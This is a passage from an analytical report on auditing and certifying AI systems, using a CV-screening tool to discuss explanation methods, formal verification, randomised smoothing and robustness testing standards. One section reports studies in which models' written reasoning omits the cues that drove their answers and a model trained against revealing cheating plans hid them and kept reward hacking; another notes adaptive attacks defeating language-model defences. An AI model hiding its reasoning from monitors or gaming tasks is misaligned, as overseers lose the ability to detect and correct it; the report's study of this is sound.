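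The formula doesn't define the expected score when only her ethnicity is known. One accepted method, called interventional, draws the missing postcode at random from all applicants. Half of them live in each area, so the expected score stays at 70. The other accepted method, called conditional, draws the postcode only from applicants of her ethnicity. They all live in Southside, so the expected score is 60.

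| How to fill in unknown features | v(nothing) | v(postcode) | v(ethnicity) | v(both) | Credit to postcode | Credit to ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From all applicants | 70 | 60 | 70 | 60 | −10 | 0 |
| From applicants who share the known features | 70 | 60 | 60 | 60 | −5 | −5 |

In the second row, whichever feature appears first changes the score by −10 and the other then adds nothing, so each gets half the credit.

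Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The first shows that the model's code doesn't use ethnicity, which matters if the vendor is accused of deliberately treating people differently. The second shows that knowing an applicant's ethnicity helps predict the score. An auditor looking for bias might clear the tool after reading the first and fail it after reading the second, although in both cases every applicant from group B scores 20 points less than every applicant from group A. A vendor could also compare the applicant only with other people from Southside, and both features would then get zero because there would be no difference in score to explain. Most hiring tools never receive ethnicity as an input, so their explanations wouldn't list it.

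*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that this difficulty is general. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete, partly because equally accurate models may rely on different features. The paper includes a template for disclosing how unstable a ranking is, which would at least alert the auditor that postcode and ethnicity are hard to separate.

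### Metrics for explanations

Researchers have proposed several ways to measure explanation quality. To test faithfulness, an assessor can delete the features that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the model's score changes more than it does after random deletions. But a CV with its job history blanked out is unlike anything the model has seen before, so the score may change because the document is unusual. A variant called "Remove and Retrain" retrains the model without the deleted features, but that produces a different model and requires access that outsiders seldom have. The assessor could also compare the explanation with the features' true importance, but this is typically unknown outside artificial test data, as *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) points out.

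An explanation method is stable if it gives similar explanations for similar CVs and the same explanation each time it is run on the same CV. LIME, a popular method, fits a simple model to the AI system's outputs for many slightly altered copies of the input. Because the alterations are random, two runs on the same CV can give different explanations. A method can also be stable without showing how the system scored each CV. For example, a tool that gave every applicant the explanation "your experience affected your score" would be perfectly stable.

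An explanation's simplicity is usually measured by the number of factors it lists. Five factors are easier to read than 50, but if the other 45 account for most of the model's output, the short list is misleading.

None of these metrics involves testing explanations on people. An assessor can instead test whether people who have seen an explanation predict the model's output better, which the TS 6254 draft calls simulatability, or correct more of its mistakes. These two abilities may not improve together. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran controlled, preregistered experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The models made identical predictions, but participants saw a model with either two features or eight, and saw either its inner workings or only its output.

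Participants who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely. People who saw a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, which the researchers suspected was due to information overload. These participants weren't professionals, and recruiters may well behave differently. But a certificate based on how well people can predict the tool could reward a design that makes recruiters worse at overruling it.

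### When explanation methods disagree

A certifier might avoid choosing a metric by running several explanation methods and trusting whatever they agree on, if they agree often enough. Krishna and colleagues studied how often they do. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at US technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most were concerned about differences in which features ranked highest, the order of those features, and whether each one pushed the result up or down.

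The researchers then applied six methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and Integrated Gradients, to models trained on four data sets. Integrated Gradients adds up how sensitive the model is to each feature along a path from a reference input to the real one. One data set, from the criminal risk tool COMPAS, had only seven features, yet 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked them in partly opposite orders for several defendants. On news articles, where each word is a feature, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same positions. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they worked with large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Integrated Gradients and another method was 0.001 when they worked with single pixels.

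In a separate survey, 25 researchers and practitioners each compared five pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and said which they would rely on when the two disagreed. They chose SHAP 67% of the time when it was an option and a simpler gradient method 7% of the time. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how new it was, and another third were based on intuition. One participant thought that an explanation listing only age and race might be a sign of biased data, which an auditor should investigate. Others preferred explanations that looked sensible, so they would tend to reject an accurate explanation of a strange model.

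In the study's best-known figure, 86% of responses described arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. That is 12 of 14 people. The figure is good evidence that the profession had no settled procedure in 2022, but the sample is too small to reliably estimate how many practitioners lack one.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) partly defends the methods by arguing that a disagreement between two of them is informative only if both explain the same output, use the same reference point and treat missing features the same way. The two explanations for the Southside applicant would fail that condition, so their disagreement doesn't show that either is faulty. The argument is fair, and the paper's reporting checklist would help a certifier spot such cases, but someone still has to decide which question to ask in the audit.

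A more worrying response is to make the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods a training objective, so developers can control how much the methods disagree. This could be useful if it leads to models that are easier to explain. But if a certification scheme set a minimum level of agreement, vendors would have a reason to train for it, and two methods can agree on a wrong explanation. Researchers have also shown that developers can manipulate explanations to mislead an auditor.

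### What attributions cannot tell you

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) identifies a problem that agreement wouldn't solve. It considers methods that are both "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the score being explained and the average reference score. It is linear if it treats each feature's contribution separately whenever the model simply adds those contributions together. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, which people often cite as reasons to trust them.

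Suppose two models score applicants only on years of experience. Both average 60 over all applicants and give 70 to an applicant with five years. Any complete method must attribute +10 to experience in both models, so her explanation is identical. But a sixth year would raise her score to 73 in one model and lower it to 67 in the other, which marks people down as overqualified.

The general proof uses the same idea. It keeps the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and changes its behaviour far away, where other reference applicants are, until the attribution reaches any chosen value. A sufficiently flexible class of models, such as ordinary neural networks, therefore contains pairs that behave in opposite ways near the applicant but give her the same attribution. Someone might use a rule based on attributions alone to detect models in which more experience lowers the score. If the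 rule is guaranteed to catch 90% of them, then for some models in which experience helps, it will raise a false alarm at least 90% of the time, which makes it no better than guessing in the worst case.

Worst cases may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary models. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets and explained each network's output on 20 examples. To measure each feature's actual effect, they moved it up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing at whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

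Except for simple linear models, the theorem rules out treating attributions as general evidence of what would happen if a CV changed. Attributions may still be useful for other purposes. To find out how a change would affect the score, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times on altered inputs. The auditor can do this for the CV tool by adding a year of experience to several hundred CVs and comparing the scores.

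### Written reasoning from language models

If the CV tool uses a language model, the vendor may skip these methods and ask the model to write out its reasons. The result is persuasive because it reads like a recruiter's notes. But Karvonen and Marks found that a model's explanations can omit race and gender even when changing those signals reverses its decision.

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested the same problem with multiple-choice questions. They added cues irrelevant to the right answer, such as rearranging the worked examples so that the correct option was always (A). The cues reduced the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36%. The models wrote plausible arguments for their wrong answers and hardly ever mentioned the cues.

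Newer "reasoning" models write a long chain of steps before they answer, but those steps can leave out what caused the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested this by giving models hints about the answers. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones, but the test would be easy to repeat on whatever model a vendor uses.

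Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Baker and colleagues (2025), in OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, penalised a model when its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. Under strong pressure, it learned to hide the plan and went on cheating, so they advise against optimising written reasoning in this way. Google reported a similar effect in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (13 October 2026). During one training run, it had accidentally applied a shortcut-taking penalty to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

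A certifier should be equally careful. If a CV tool could fail an audit because its reasoning mentioned an applicant's age, the vendor might train the model to stop mentioning age, and the auditor would lose a useful clue to investigate. Even when the reasoning doesn't mention age, the auditor has to change the age on some CVs and compare the scores.

### Can one score cover all this?

Some proposals combine several metrics into a single number. Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, defines an "Explainability Debt Score", the share of a system's decisions that lack a good enough explanation. Each explanation gets a quality score from three components:

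Quality = 0.5 × confidence + 0.3 × agreement + 0.2 × stability

Confidence is the share of the variation in the prediction that the top eight SHAP features account for. Agreement compares the feature rankings from SHAP and LIME, and stability measures whether similar decisions get similar explanations from week to week. An explanation needs a quality score of at least 0.75 to pass. Compliance staff, lawyers, engineers and business managers set that threshold over four weeks of consultation, and the weights also came from consultation.

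Pathak applied this to a fraud detector that handled 50,000 transactions a day, using weekly samples of 500 decisions. The detector's accuracy stayed at about 98%, but the share of decisions without a good enough explanation rose from 11% to 23% over a year. Among transactions above $10,000, which matter most to customers and regulators, the share was 62%. Audits don't commonly track explanations over time or report high-stakes decisions separately, though both are good ideas.

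The score is much less convincing. Good results on two components can offset a poor one. If confidence and stability are both 1 and agreement is only 0.2, the quality score is 0.76 and the explanation passes, although SHAP and LIME rank the features quite differently. None of the components tests whether the explanation is faithful or whether people understand it. The postcode model would probably score close to 1, because a single feature determines everything and both methods would find it every week.

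The case study is a weak basis for a standard because it covers one unnamed fraud detector and contains inconsistencies. Pathak describes the 23% on the day of an audit as a breach, but the stated limit was 25%. The claim that the breach was predictable six months earlier depends on a rise of 0.8 percentage points a week, or about 41 points over the year, but the reported results rose by 12. The paper also treats Article 13 as requiring an explanation of any individual decision on demand since August 2026, but that article covers information for the organisations using a system and doesn't yet apply.

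### Requiring models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. A post-hoc explanation that matched the black-box model perfectly could replace it. Any other explanation will sometimes be wrong, and the person reading it can't tell when.

Simple models are not always less accurate on data in tables, though that is the usual objection to them. In the study by Krishna and colleagues, logistic regression, which adds up weighted features much like the points system, predicted COMPAS risk groups with 84% accuracy, the same as a neural network. On German loan data it reached 74%, against 70% for the neural network, but that test had only 200 applicants, so the four-point difference means little.

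The case for readable models is weaker for CVs. Someone has to turn free text into features such as "years of relevant experience" before a points system can use it, and if a language model does that, the hard-to-explain part has only moved to an earlier step. A readable model can also be unfair. A rule that subtracts 20 points for living in Southside is clear but still shuts out group B. Its clarity does make it easier to find and challenge, so for tools that work on structured data, it seems reasonable to require a readable model or evidence that none performs well enough. This would also spare the assessor from scoring faithfulness.

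### Disclosure, and a test that could work

Anyone setting a pass mark for explanations of other models would have to choose a purpose, an audience, a method, a reference group and a way to handle correlated features. The right choices for a CV ranker may be wrong for a medical scanner. Standards writers have therefore mostly settled for guidance and disclosure. An auditor can verify that a vendor has described its method and its limits even if experts disagree about which method is best.

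The statement "we use SHAP" leaves out almost everything that mattered in the Southside example. To make the disclosure useful, the vendor would have to add the reference group, how it handles missing features, how much the explanations change between runs, and the results of any tests with recruiters or applicants.

Counterfactual explanations can also be scored pass or fail. If the tool's explanation is that three more years of experience would have put an applicant on the shortlist, an assessor can add those years to her CV, run the same version of the model against the same competitors, and check whether she is shortlisted. If 200 randomly chosen explanations all pass, the assessor can be 95% confident that at least 98.5% of such explanations are true.

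Even this test lets the vendor choose which explanation to report. An applicant from Southside might have reached the shortlist with either four more years of experience or a Northside address, and the vendor would presumably report the experience. A standard would have to require the vendor to try changing the postcode and other likely stand-ins for ethnicity, and to report any that change the result.

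## Measuring robustness by proof and by testing

An explanation test checks that a CV's score changes when it should, such as when three years of experience are added. A robustness test checks that the score stays the same after an irrelevant change, such as a new font. The vendor met its robustness target last year because reformatting changed scores by only 3 points on average, although the scores of a few of the 200 test CVs changed by 30 points.

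ISO/IEC's definition of robustness demands far more, because it covers performance "under any circumstances". *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can assess robustness without first specifying what should be robust and what it should be robust to.

### Robustness of what, and to what

A robustness standard for the CV tool could require the applicant's score, her rank or her place on the shortlist to stay stable. If the cutoff is 60, an applicant with 95 points can lose 30 and still get an interview, while an applicant with 60 misses out if she loses one. An average change of 3 points therefore doesn't show how many applicants crossed the cutoff.

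The choice also depends on which errors do the most harm. Tamponi and colleagues contrast a child-safety video filter with a shoplifter detector. The filter should block some harmless videos rather than let a harmful one through, while the detector's owner may accept false alarms to catch most thieves. A test of overall accuracy could miss a rise in the most harmful kind of error.

The changes that a system must withstand are called perturbations, and they come from different places:

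| Kind of change | Example for the CV tool | What the assessor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Natural perturbation | A skewed scan, a typo or a two-column layout | Altered copies of ordinary CVs |
| Distribution shift | A tool trained on British CVs ranks applicants in Portugal | CVs from the new population, and a way to tell which rankings are right |
| Adversarial input | An applicant designs a CV to exploit a weakness in the tool | Skilled testers who search for failures |

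Good results on one kind of input change are poor evidence of robustness to other kinds. A CV-screening tool may handle every typo in a British CV correctly and still misjudge Portuguese qualifications.

Official texts also differ on what robustness includes. Article 15 of the AI Act covers errors and faults in one paragraph and treats adversarial inputs as a cybersecurity matter in the next. ISO/IEC's latest draft on robustness counts resistance to adversarial inputs as part of robustness. A vendor that calls its tool "robust" should therefore say whether that includes resistance to deliberate attacks.

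Any test must fall far short of covering "any circumstances". If the assessor lists just 20 things that might be unusual about a CV, each either present or absent, they can combine in 1,048,576 ways for every CV in the test. The list also omits anything nobody thought of.

### What a proof covers

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated region, including inputs nobody has tested. In July 2023, ISO/IEC published the second part of its 24029 series, which deals with such "formal methods" for neural networks. The 2022 draft of that part, *Methodology for the use of formal methods*, distinguishes local robustness, which concerns small changes to one input, from global robustness, which concerns all permitted inputs.

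In its most common form, local robustness around an input *x* means:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in which no value differs from *x* by more than ε

Here f(x) is the system's decision and ε is the largest change allowed in any one value. For a photograph, the values are the brightness levels of the pixels. For a CV tool that uses structured data, they might be years of experience and test scores, all measured on a common scale.

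The guarantee applies only to the input in question, so an assessor would have to repeat the proof for, say, 1,000 applicants' CVs and report the share of proofs that succeeded. That share is an estimate from a sample, like the result of any other test. Global guarantees avoid this problem, but someone has to define the permitted inputs. According to the draft, this is easier for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, whose inputs have clear physical meanings, than for images, where a single pixel means nothing by itself.

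A program called a verifier takes the network, the property to prove and usually a time limit. It returns a proof, a counterexample (an input in the region that breaks the property) or no conclusion.

Many verifiers work by calculating bounds. Suppose a small network starts with a score of 60, adds one intermediate value and subtracts another. Both values always equal the same input, which lies between 0 and 1, so the score is always 60. A simple verifier bounds each value separately, without using the fact that they are equal. It calculates that the score is between 59 and 61, so it can't prove that the score stays above 59.5.

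The verifier can then split the input's range into quarters. Within each quarter, the two values differ by at most 0.25, so the score is at least 59.75 and the proof succeeds. But splitting the ranges of 20 inputs into quarters would create about a trillion regions. Good verifiers use tighter bounds and split ranges selectively, but the number of regions can still grow very quickly with the size of the problem.

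### How large a network a verifier can handle

The best recent evidence on scale comes from an annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, which suggests that AI may soon make verifiers easier to build.

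The 94% does not measure how likely a verifier is to succeed on a vendor's product, because entrants proposed many of the problems themselves and chose sizes that their tools might be able to handle. The largest network had 138 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but it accounted for only 18 problems, some of which allowed just one pixel to change. The two vision transformers, which are similar in design to today's large language models, had 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, compared with billions in those models. Their designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow, and they classified only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

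Even networks trained to be easy to verify can take a long time to check. Ladner and colleagues report results for six such image classifiers on 10,000 test images each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the winning verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 checks. One network had an ordinary accuracy of 83.5% and a provable accuracy of 66.0%. Provable accuracy is the share of images classified correctly with a proof that the classification is stable, in this case when each colour value changes by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. A network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8 steps had an ordinary accuracy of 57.2% and a provable accuracy of 35.5%.

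Verifiers make mistakes too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect verdict or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and the fourth-placed tool 94 times. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but most verifiers don't yet produce proofs that a separate program can check. The competition's organisers hope to require such proofs eventually. Until then, a certifier who relies on a verifier would be wise to run a second one.

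Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while computers round numbers. A result very close to the decision boundary can therefore depend on the software or hardware that runs the network, so the proof has to match the version the vendor sells.

Developers can also build a network so that its output can't change faster than a known limit. If a one-unit change in the input can move a score by at most 10 points, an applicant 5 points above the cutoff will stay above it for any change smaller than half a unit. *LipNeXt* (2026) applies this approach to models with billions of parameters, far larger than those in the competition. The approach helps vendors design new models but doesn't help auditors assess existing ones.

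### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the inside of the model. It makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the most common answer has a probability *p* of more than one half. No change to the input smaller than the following radius can then alter the answer:

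R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

In a normal distribution, a share *p* of values lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the guaranteed radius is about 1.16.

The formula comes from the worst case. Changing the input by a distance *d* moves the cloud of noisy copies by *d*/σ standard deviations. At worst, this lowers the probability of the original answer from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). The answer stays the same as long as that probability is above one half, which is guaranteed when *d* is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

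Nobody knows *p* exactly, so an assessor has to estimate it and use the lower end of a confidence interval. If 99% of the noisy copies give the same answer, the radius at 95% confidence depends on how many copies there were:

| Noisy copies | Lower bound for *p* | Guaranteed radius (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95.3% | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 98.3% | 1.06 |
| 100,000 | 98.9% | 1.15 |

According to *RRISE* (2026), the researchers who developed this form of smoothing in 2019 used up to 100,000 copies per image, which would take more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor for 50,000 images. The sample can also be misleading and the guarantee false, though *LipNeXt* puts the chance of this below 0.1% in typical work. The model usually needs special training to cope with noise, as *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) explains. The guarantee covers only the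 smoothed version, so a vendor that sells the original model can't rely on it.

A radius of 1.16 may mean little to a user even when the guarantee is correct. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their values. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three values per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.16 allows every value to change by about 0.3% of the scale, which nobody would notice. It doesn't allow a single black pixel to turn white, which is a distance of 1.73. Moving the whole picture slightly to one side can exceed the radius many times over, although a person would see the same picture.

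Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that people easily mistake such guarantees for security. The guarantees usually don't cover rotations and shifts. They also show that an answer is stable, not that it is right. A CV tool that gave every applicant 50 points would be provably robust to any change in a CV. Similarly, if an attacker has already altered an input, the wrong answer it produces can have a guaranteed radius of its own. Cullen and colleagues worry that users could drop other safeguards because a system is called "certified".

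A small certified radius doesn't prove that a model is fragile. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes a considerable gap between the robustness the method guarantees and the robustness observed in tests. The model's true limit lies between the guaranteed radius and the smallest change known to break the model.

### Pass marks in the draft standard for statistical tests

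Most vendors will have to rely on tests because their models are too large or their perturbations too untidy for a proof. The third part of the series, the draft ISO/IEC's *Methodology for the use of statistical methods* (2025), describes how to test neural networks. Voting on the draft had closed by the end of April 2026, but ISO/IEC still listed it as under development that June. Three of its methods lead to a pass or fail:

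| Measure | What it measures | Example for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | The fall in accuracy between normal and unusual conditions | 90% of decisions are right for clean files and 84% for scans, a drop of 6 points |
| Failure rate | The share of individual tests that the system fails | Reformatting changes the shortlist decision for 4 CVs in 100 |
| Probability of violation | The estimated chance that a random change breaks a stated property | A random set of typos has a 1 in 50,000 chance of removing an applicant from the shortlist |

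The first two can give opposite verdicts on the same results. Suppose the tool makes the right decision on 900 of 1,000 CVs. After reformatting, it gets 60 of those 900 wrong but gets 50 of the other 100 right. Its accuracy falls by only one point, to 89%, although changing the font or layout changed the outcome for 110 applicants. The tool would pass if the vendor had allowed a 2-point drop in accuracy, but fail if the vendor had allowed a 5% failure rate.

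For each of the three measures, the draft requires the organisation to set a threshold before the assessment, base it on the task, the context and existing good practice, and justify it in writing. The draft suggests no values, so a maximum drop of 2 points or of 20 could conform if the organisation can defend it. The organisation can set the threshold when it first plans the system, or wait until the design stage and take the model's baseline performance into account. Waiting may make the targets more realistic, but it also lets a vendor see how well its model performs before choosing a limit.

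Two other methods are only for comparing models. One estimates the smallest change that would alter a decision, and the other measures how sharply the model's outputs curve. The draft recommends against using either alone as an absolute assessment of robustness. An employer could use them to choose between two CV tools, but a certifier would have no basis for passing either tool.

The draft is stricter about how organisations test. They must justify their choice of data and test each perturbation separately where possible, as well as in meaningful combinations. Once the system is in use, they must regularly collect new data and check it against the same thresholds. Under these rules, the vendor could hardly rely on one average from 200 reformatted CVs.

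A system can also count as robust if it detects inputs it can't handle and passes them to a person. The assessor then tests how reliably the system detects such inputs. This makes more sense for a badly blurred CV than requiring an accurate score, provided the recruiter actually reads the CV.

### How many tests a claim needs

If a system's true failure rate is *f*, the chance that it passes all of *n* independent tests is (1 − f)ⁿ. A system with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests. So 300 tests without a failure support the claim, with 95% confidence, that a system's failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of tests.

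To show that the tool fails less than once in 10,000 times, the vendor would need about 30,000 tests with no failures, or about 47,000 with one failure. For a tool that scores two million applicants a year, a failure rate of 1% would affect 20,000 people and a rate of one in 10,000 would affect 200.

These numbers apply to each condition separately. Ten perturbations and every pair of them make 55 conditions, which would take 16,500 tests at the 1% level and 1.65 million at the one-in-10,000 level. That many tests may be practical for typos and layouts, because software can reformat CVs and compare the scores automatically. Testing for distribution shift is much harder, because somebody has to find real applicants from the new population and judge who was qualified.

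The tests must also be independent. If the vendor takes ten CVs and reformats each in 30 ways, it has 300 results but may have learned little more than it would from ten tests. Ten independent tests without a failure can only support an upper limit of 26% on the failure rate. A vendor should therefore report how many different CVs it started from as well as how many tests it ran.

### When someone is trying to make the system fail

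All these calculations assume that future inputs resemble a random sample of the tests, but an attacker deliberately picks inputs that fail. Suppose one in 10,000 variants of a CV gets an undeserved high score. Someone who tries 30,000 random variants has a 95% chance of finding one, and someone who learns from the tool's responses will probably need far fewer attempts. The failure stops being rare if that person shares the trick online.

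Results can therefore look excellent until testers adapt their attacks to the defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr et al., 2020) examined 13 published defences, mostly for image classifiers, and found ways around all of them, although the developers had tried to test against adaptive attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 defences for language models, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

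Cullen and colleagues describe a cycle in which researchers break each new defence and then propose another. A good score against a fixed set of attacks shows that the system resists those attacks, but may become worthless once somebody studies the defence. A search that finds no failures doesn't prove the system is safe either. The verification competition includes problems with known failures that standard searches tend to miss.

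The ISO/IEC draft has only a short passage on measuring adversarial robustness. It suggests counting misclassifications under a fixed maximum perturbation and names some techniques, but doesn't require testers to adapt their attacks to the system's defences. A certifier could tell skilled testers how the defence works, set fixed limits on their time and attempts, and report these conditions with the result. A certificate for adversarial robustness should probably also expire sooner than one for resistance to typos.

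The main advantage of a proof is that it holds however clever the attacker is. But it holds only within the stated region, where each value changes by at most ε, and a job applicant can leave that region by rewriting her entire CV.

### Language models and agents

For images, a small numerical change roughly corresponds to a change that people wouldn't notice. Text has no equally good measure. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, and a complete rewrite may preserve it. Before testing whether a language model treats two CVs alike, somebody has to decide that "managed five people" and "led a team of five" mean the same thing.

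The verification competition includes a language benchmark that shows how far proofs are from covering a whole language model. Its designers took sentences, such as questions asking a chatbot whether it is human, and generated variants meant to keep the same meaning. A language model turned each variant into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier then tried to prove that a classifier with about 4,000 parameters gave the right answer everywhere in the smallest box containing all the variants of a sentence. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a phrasing the designers didn't generate may fall outside the box. The designers found no agreed benchmarks in earlier work on verifying language systems.

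Smoothing has a similar difficulty. *CluCERT* (2025) describes the use of smoothing for text as limited and proposes filtering the altered texts to keep only those with a consistent meaning. The guarantee then depends on how accurately the filter identifies those texts.

AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools, can fail in additional ways. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose testing agents against three kinds of change: faults, such as a tool timing out or returning an error; environment changes, such as a database listing its columns in a different order; and prompt rewordings, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription". For each kind, the robustness score is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1.

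This score is simple to calculate and separates robustness from ability, but a pass mark based on it could favour a less capable agent. An agent that completes 40% of its tasks under both conditions scores 1, while one that falls from 90% to 81% scores 0.9. Averaging the three kinds of change can also hide a serious weakness. An agent that keeps 60% of its accuracy when tools fail, but is unaffected by the other changes, gets an overall score of 0.87. A certifier would need a minimum for ordinary accuracy and a separate limit for each kind of change.

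Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over about two years on two benchmarks, but did not test adversarial attacks. Reliability, which in their study also includes consistency between runs and the ability to predict failure, improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much faster. Stronger models have come out since, so the scores may be out of date, but the study is a good reason to measure reliability directly rather than infer it from ability.

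The three categories are a sensible starting point, but another team could reasonably choose different ones. Karvonen and Marks found that adding a company's careers page to a hiring prompt could create gaps between groups. A robustness test of typos, timeouts and rewordings would have missed this effect.

### Spain's robustness guide

Spain's AI regulator, AESIA (2025), has a practical guide to robustness that providers can use until the European standard on accuracy and robustness is ready. The guide came out of a national pilot in which companies worked with the authorities on the AI Act's requirements. It isn't legally binding, and AESIA plans to update it as the standards develop.

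The guide is most useful on the practices surrounding the model. It recommends that providers test on the same hardware that customers will use, give users a way to monitor robustness, and update the documentation after every relevant change. In one example, a system that ranks employees for promotion may have incomplete records for some of them, so the provider has it list the employees with less information than average. Staff can then fill the gaps, which would help those employees more than most formal tests would.

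It is much weaker on measurement. Providers choose their own metrics and thresholds, and most of the "robustness" metrics on offer are ordinary measures of accuracy, such as the F1 score or the area under the ROC curve. These can show robustness only if the assessor compares their values before and after a perturbation. In another example, the provider tests a detector of false police reports by randomly changing 5% of the words in each report. The example doesn't specify how much the result may change, or how to exclude word changes that alter the allegation.

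The guide also advises providers to repeat the process until they reach the desired robustness, and its promotion example lets them choose some thresholds during development. Repeated testing is fine while engineers are improving a model, but it can't serve as the final test. Suppose a system has a true failure rate of 1% and passes only if it gets through 300 tests without a failure. It has about a 5% chance of passing on one attempt. If the provider tries 20 times with fresh tests, without changing the system, the chance of at least one pass is about 63%. A certifier would have to see every attempt, or run one final test on data the provider has never used.

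A section on certifying robustness recommends considering two licences that restrict harmful uses of software, along with a foundation's certification or seal. A licence may discourage misuse, but it does not show that a system keeps working when its inputs change.

### Would standards for each sector help?

Tamponi and colleagues blame this vagueness on standards written to cover every kind of AI at once. CEN-CENELEC adopted the first part of the 24029 series as a European document in December 2023, but that part is an overview of methods. The series deals only with neural networks, so it doesn't cover a CV tool that adds up points. In its formal request to the standards bodies, the Commission asks for at least a range of technical options, with guidance on choosing among them, and allows specifications for particular fields.

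Like Bisconti and Galisai, *Lost in Vagueness* proposes adding standards for each field to the general ones. For robustness, these would list the relevant perturbations and suitable tests. Standards bodies would also maintain a public collection of good practice, which providers could add to between official updates. The 24029-3 draft, which appeared a month after the paper, supplies some of the missing method, but leaves each organisation to choose the perturbations and thresholds.

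The paper's comparison of two medical studies shows how difficult this would be. Both studies used the same general type of neural network to detect disease in images, and both compared the same accuracy measure before and after a change. One tested whether a model that detects kidney cancer in tissue slides could resist six kinds of deliberate attack. The other tested whether a model trained on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital could also detect signs of tuberculosis in American data. A standard for medical imaging would have to require both tests, even when one makes little sense for a particular product, or let the provider choose between them. Letting the provider choose would bring back the discretion that the standard was meant to reduce.

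Narrower standards would fit better, but there would be a great many to write and update. The Joint Research Centre prefers a small number of general standards, with sector-specific additions only where strictly necessary. The proposed list of perturbations could never be complete either, and a collection that relies on providers' contributions may favour tests that their products already pass.

Still, a short list for hiring tools seems achievable. It could include scanned CVs, common layouts, foreign qualifications, career breaks and several languages, with a minimum number of different CVs for each. Experts could write it without first agreeing on a threshold. If two vendors ran their tools on the same altered CVs, an employer could compare the failure rates and see which tool was more likely to reject someone because of a two-column layout.

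## Trade-offs among the properties and changes after the audit

Suppose the CV tool passes a separate test of each property. Given clean files, it shortlists qualified applicants from groups A and B at the same rate. Its explanations remain accurate when an assessor edits the CVs. Reformatting changes the shortlist decision for 40 of 1,000 applicants, which is within the vendor's 5% limit. But if 900 of the applicants belong to group A and 100 to group B, those 40 could be 18 people from A and 22 from B. The failure rate would then be 2% in group A and 22% in group B. The bias test would miss this because it used only clean files, and the robustness test would miss it because it didn't separate the groups.

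An assessor can solve that problem by reporting robustness results for each group. A harder problem is that improving one property can change another.

### Robust training and gaps between groups

The usual way to make a model resist attacks is adversarial training. Developers alter the training examples to cause errors, then train the model to get the altered examples right. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, found that this helps some classes of input much more than others. They trained the same type of network normally and adversarially on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with equal numbers from ten classes. These were the error rates for four of them:

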